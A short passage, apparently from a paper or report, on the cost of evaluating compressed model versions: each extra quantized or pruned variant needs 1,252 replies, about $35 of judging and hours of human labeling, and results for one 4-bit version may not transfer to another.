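The money and labor needed for testing grow with the number of served versions. Once a developer has results for the full model and the control, each additional version takes 1,252 replies, about $35 in judging and several hours of human labeling. A provider with one 4-bit version can easily test it. A company that supports dozens of combinations of precision, pruning rate and serving software may have to choose which to test, even though results for one 4-bit version may not hold for another.
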